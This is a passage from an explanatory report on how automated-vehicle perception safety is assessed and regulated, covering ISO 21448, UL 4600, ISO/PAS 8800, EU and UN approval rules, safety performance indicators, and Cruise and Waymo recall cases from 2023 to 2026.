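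Crash investigators would also lose evidence. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because the software had recorded each classification and predicted path. With only a single network's commands, investigators would have learned that the car didn't brake, but not whether it had failed to detect the woman or misjudged where she was going.

The objections are stronger about the effort of gathering evidence and diagnosing failures than about whether the final claim about risk can be supported. A developer with enough representative driving could support that claim without an object list, but would have to collect much of the evidence again after each retraining. A separate checker restores part of the interface and makes a proof possible again for whatever its own sensors can reliably detect. In Bansal and colleagues' design, that means obstacles tall enough for the lidar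 to detect and not moving into the car's path.

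## Who judges the evidence, and what have failures on the road shown?

The developer judges most of the evidence itself. Independent assessors check whether the developer's safety case is complete, certification bodies mostly examine its working procedures, and regulators read its documents and run a limited number of tests. US recall reports from 2023 to 2026 describe perception and planning errors that still occurred on public roads.

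### Assessors inside and outside the company

Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers the decision to release a function. ISO lists a subclause called "Recommendation for SOTIF release", but only the heading is public, and it does not show who makes the recommendation.

Under UL 4600, experts within the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. An independent assessor, who can work for the same company, mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable.

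In the stop-sign example, an independent assessor would notice if no test report supported the claim about fog. But the technical question of whether images from German roads can support a claim about UK roads is left mainly to the team's own experts. They know the detector best, but they have the most to lose from a delayed release.

The public learns little from either assessment. UL 4600 does not require a developer to show its safety case to anyone outside the company, and the assessment report gives only the degree of conformance. UL (2023) calls a trusted, independent third party "a crucial element for safety". UL Solutions sells such assessments, so it has an interest in this view. But an outside assessor has less at stake in the release date than the team that built the car.

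### What an ISO/PAS 8800 certificate covers

Certification bodies have certified company processes and individual products under ISO/PAS 8800. Geely became the first car maker with a certificate for its AI safety process, according to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025). A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate for the management processes of Dongfeng Motor's development and research centre.

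A process certificate is evidence that a company has, for instance, a procedure for finding gaps in its training data, but not that its engineers found the gaps in a particular dataset or chose strict enough thresholds for a detector.

*Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports that the chip-design company Synopsys obtained the first product certificate in May 2026. This goes further than a process certificate because an assessor evaluated something that Synopsys sells. But a car maker that builds on a supplier's certified product still has to show that its own detector finds pedestrians. Even a certificate for a complete detector would not show that the car is safe, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

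### The EU checks the argument by sampling it

Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to seek EU approval for fully automated vehicles, for up to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a type-approval authority decides whether to grant it. The manufacturer submits a description of the system and its safety concept, and keeps its confidential analyses open for inspection. Those analyses must cover situations in which the system misinterprets its surroundings.

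The authority spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has built what it describes. It also tests selected functions on a track and observes the vehicle in real traffic. The critical scenarios it checks can include objects that are hard to detect.

The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A vehicle that is safer on average therefore does not qualify if it increases risk in one of those scenarios. This multiplies the evidence required, because each scenario needs its own comparison, and an authority that reviews only a sample of the argument may not examine the weakest comparison.

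The regulation refers to ISO 21448 only indirectly, by requiring assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the preliminary version of ISO 21448 from 2019. This requirement does not oblige the manufacturer to conform to either standard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the outdated reference to ISO/PAS 21448 unchanged.

The amendment allows unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, where the car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The rules test these cars' perception unusually directly. The manufacturer specifies a "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place this object in the car's path, for example behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop.

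Anyone watching can see whether the car passes the test, but the manufacturer chooses the test object. If the manufacturer specified a standing toddler, the basic tests would not include a crawling baby, although the approval authority may ask for additional scenarios.

### UN, US and UK rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved two texts on automated driving. One is draft UN Regulation 185, which will bind the countries that apply it. UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). However, the United Nations' formal notice of 30 July (2026) gives participating countries six months to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

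The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both texts require a safety case and driving at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver's. A type-approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may do so under the template.

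According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told a UN session in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. UN News and Inside Global Tech describe the texts without mentioning ISO 21448, UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800. A developer could use these three documents to prepare a safety case, but the authority would still have to judge the case.

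The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects after release, and manufacturers report recalls to it. States can also restrict where the vehicles drive. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help make deployment possible in the UK.

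### Duties after release

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 each contain a clause on the period after release, but only the headings are public. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers topics to observe in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific to learned components, with headings on field data, field risk, countermeasures, and the retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment of the AI.

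If field data showed that a detector often missed wheelchair users, the team would estimate the added risk, perhaps keep the cars away from hospital entrances for now, and collect images to retrain the network. The retrained network would then need new evidence. UL explains that UL 4600 likewise requires the safety case to justify the testing behind every software update.

EU rules also require manufacturers to collect data on safety-relevant incidents and report these incidents to the authorities. A separate certificate for the company's safety management system lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it if the company does not immediately fix major shortcomings.

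Approval before release is awkward when networks are retrained often. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add an "AI management system" to the existing UN rules. It would regulate a company's procedures for data, testing, changes and monitoring, in line with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but would set no technical requirements for the AI. An authority could examine how a company updates its networks. Good procedures can still produce a bad update, however, so evidence about each new network would matter as much as before.

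### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 includes safety performance indicators (SPIs) for checking whether a safety case remains true. An SPI compares a measurement made during operation with a limit taken from a claim in the safety case. According to UL, the third edition defines one preferred form of SPI more precisely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes draft UN guidance that also covers monitoring through SPIs.

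For example, a safety case might claim that a car stopped for a school bus drives off too early in at most one of 10,000 encounters. If the fleet meets 2,000 such buses a week, the company should see an early departure about once in five weeks. If the claim is true, a week with three or more would occur about once in 17 years. Three early departures in one week are therefore strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

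The company also has to choose how many early departures should trigger an alarm. An alarm after every early departure would go off in about one week in six even when the claim is true. Requiring three would produce few false alarms but could miss a smaller increase for months.

Perception is harder to monitor because a car cannot count the pedestrians it never detects. An SPI can instead count late detections, such as pedestrians who first appear on the object list less than 20 metres away on an open, straight road. A rise in late detections suggests that complete misses may also have become more common. Finding complete misses requires another source, such as a second sensor, a crash or a witness.

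### Cruise's hidden half of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's perception system detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out in front of the car. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that it would pull the rear section along, so the car braked too late.

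As in the Tempe crash, the software relied on an assumption that the object's observed movement contradicted. The triggering condition was the front section disappearing from view and the bus slowing down within a few seconds. Cruise did not state whether engineers wrote the rule linking the two sections or a network learned it. A written rule would be an insufficiency of specification, and a learned one would more likely be an insufficiency of performance.

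A software release ten weeks earlier had introduced the behaviour. Cruise updated all its vehicles within two days of the crash and determined that the problem would not recur. Two days is long enough to replay the crash and try variations of it, but far too short to show by driving that the new software has no other serious weakness.

### Waymo's utility pole and flooded road

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions that had to coincide:

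- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- Perception gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The car's intended path led through the pole.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Here perception detected the object but gave it a wrong property. The score presumably lets the planner ignore things it can safely drive over, such as a plastic bag. A low score for a pole is an insufficiency of performance if Waymo required a high one, and an insufficiency of specification if nobody had stated a requirement.

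The map is harder to classify. Waymo wrote that its updates would make the map meet the company's specifications near poles, which suggests that the missing edge was an ordinary mistake. However, ISO 21448 also includes map information among the possible sources of insufficiencies.

Waymo changed both the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles. Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) suggests that the car would have had no trouble driving down the middle of the alley, and that pulling over exposed the weakness. It also criticizes Waymo for not explaining how a low damage score for poles got through reviews, simulation and road testing, and the recall report does not explain this either.

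In a later case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove on. The underlying weakness looks like an insufficiency of specification, since slowing down was the wrong response to a correctly detected danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy, which excludes more weather conditions and places from the vehicles' operating conditions. Waymo applied these restrictions through weather-related controls and maps, so they don't depend on each car recognising deep water.

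### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a change to one component can make an old rule dangerous. Waymo had long designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, the software then determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

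The perception system had detected the bus, and the car had begun to respond correctly. The error was in the prediction, and it led to hazardous behaviour because the planner's rules ranked "don't obstruct" above "stay stopped". Waymo's remedy reversed that ranking, which suggests that the original ranking was an insufficiency of specification that had been harmless until the predictions changed.

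Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025. In October, engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in such events, and by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event, all 3,067 affected vehicles had the corrected software. During that time, Waymo's cars received 12 citations for the behaviour, but none of them hit anyone.

Another violation followed on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Here a person gave the car wrong information about the scene. ISO 21448 covers such cases because its scope includes remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's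 decisions.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. This shows that removing one cause need not make the behaviour rare. It does not prove that the software fix failed, since the Austin incident had a different immediate cause. An SPI that counts every early departure, whatever its cause, would show that the behaviour had persisted, which a test of the corrected rule alone would miss.

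The Austin bus also had cameras on its stop arms, and the school district reported the incidents. Such outside evidence is especially useful when the car's own record contains a wrong answer.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and entered construction zones. The cars did not recognise the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

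In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to a planner that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, to perception that did not recognise the construction zone, or to both. The wording does not show how many of the seven events involved each weakness.

The remedy addressed both. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance, which helps even when a car misses the sign. All 3,871 recalled vehicles that could drive without a person had the new software by 29 June.

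Closed lanes remained a problem, and in November California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state, three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo issued days after the ban. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy, and the other covers cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, Waymo's entire fleet.

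### What recall reports leave open

These cases are good evidence that field monitoring finds triggering conditions that release testing missed or underestimated. They also show familiar weaknesses recurring. In both the school-bus and construction-zone recalls, the planner gave one consideration too much priority over another.

Monitoring doesn't ensure a quick repair, though. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo wrote that it had identified such collisions as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024. The scenario was known and hazardous, in SOTIF's terms, while the cars kept driving. The last collision occurred while Waymo was still installing the final update.

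Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the reports because they don't state how often the cars handled the same situation correctly. The 13 entries in April and May would mean a failure rate of 1% if Waymo's cars had met 1,300 freeway closures in that period, but 0.01% if they had met 130,000. Waymo's long list of recalls also reflects the size of its fleet, so readers can't use it to rank the company against smaller ones.

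The companies wrote these reports themselves, and the descriptions are short. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in all five Waymo reports, so readers have to infer it from the other fields. None of the reports mentions ISO 21448, UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800, and readers cannot tell from them whether the developers followed these documents or whether doing so would have prevented the failures. In hindsight, it is easy to see that an analysis should have included a bus that hides its own front half. To test whether a method would have found this case, analysts who had never heard of the crash would have to apply it to the earlier software.

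### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo answers criticism of such failures partly with its crash record. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's claims of 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo gives the pedestrian figure as twelve times fewer injury crashes, which is the same reduction.

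These differences are large, and the earlier comparisons by Waymo and IIHS found differences in the same direction. These comparisons are the best available evidence about overall risk on the roads where the cars have driven, but they provide little information about the failures in the recalls. The school-bus behaviour caused no collisions, so crash rates don't include it. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out motorways, where the cars entered the construction zones.

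A good average can also hide a new weakness. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over some distance and a robotaxi fleet injures 8. If a software update causes two more injuries over the same distance, the fleet still injures 90% fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. Chance alone could easily produce a change from 8 to 10, so the crash rate would not reveal the problem.

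Comparing Waymo's cars directly with human drivers would help, but it requires counting opportunities as well as violations. In the Austin incident, humans drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. This doesn't show that humans pass school buses more often than Waymo's cars do, because most vehicles on the road have human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own.
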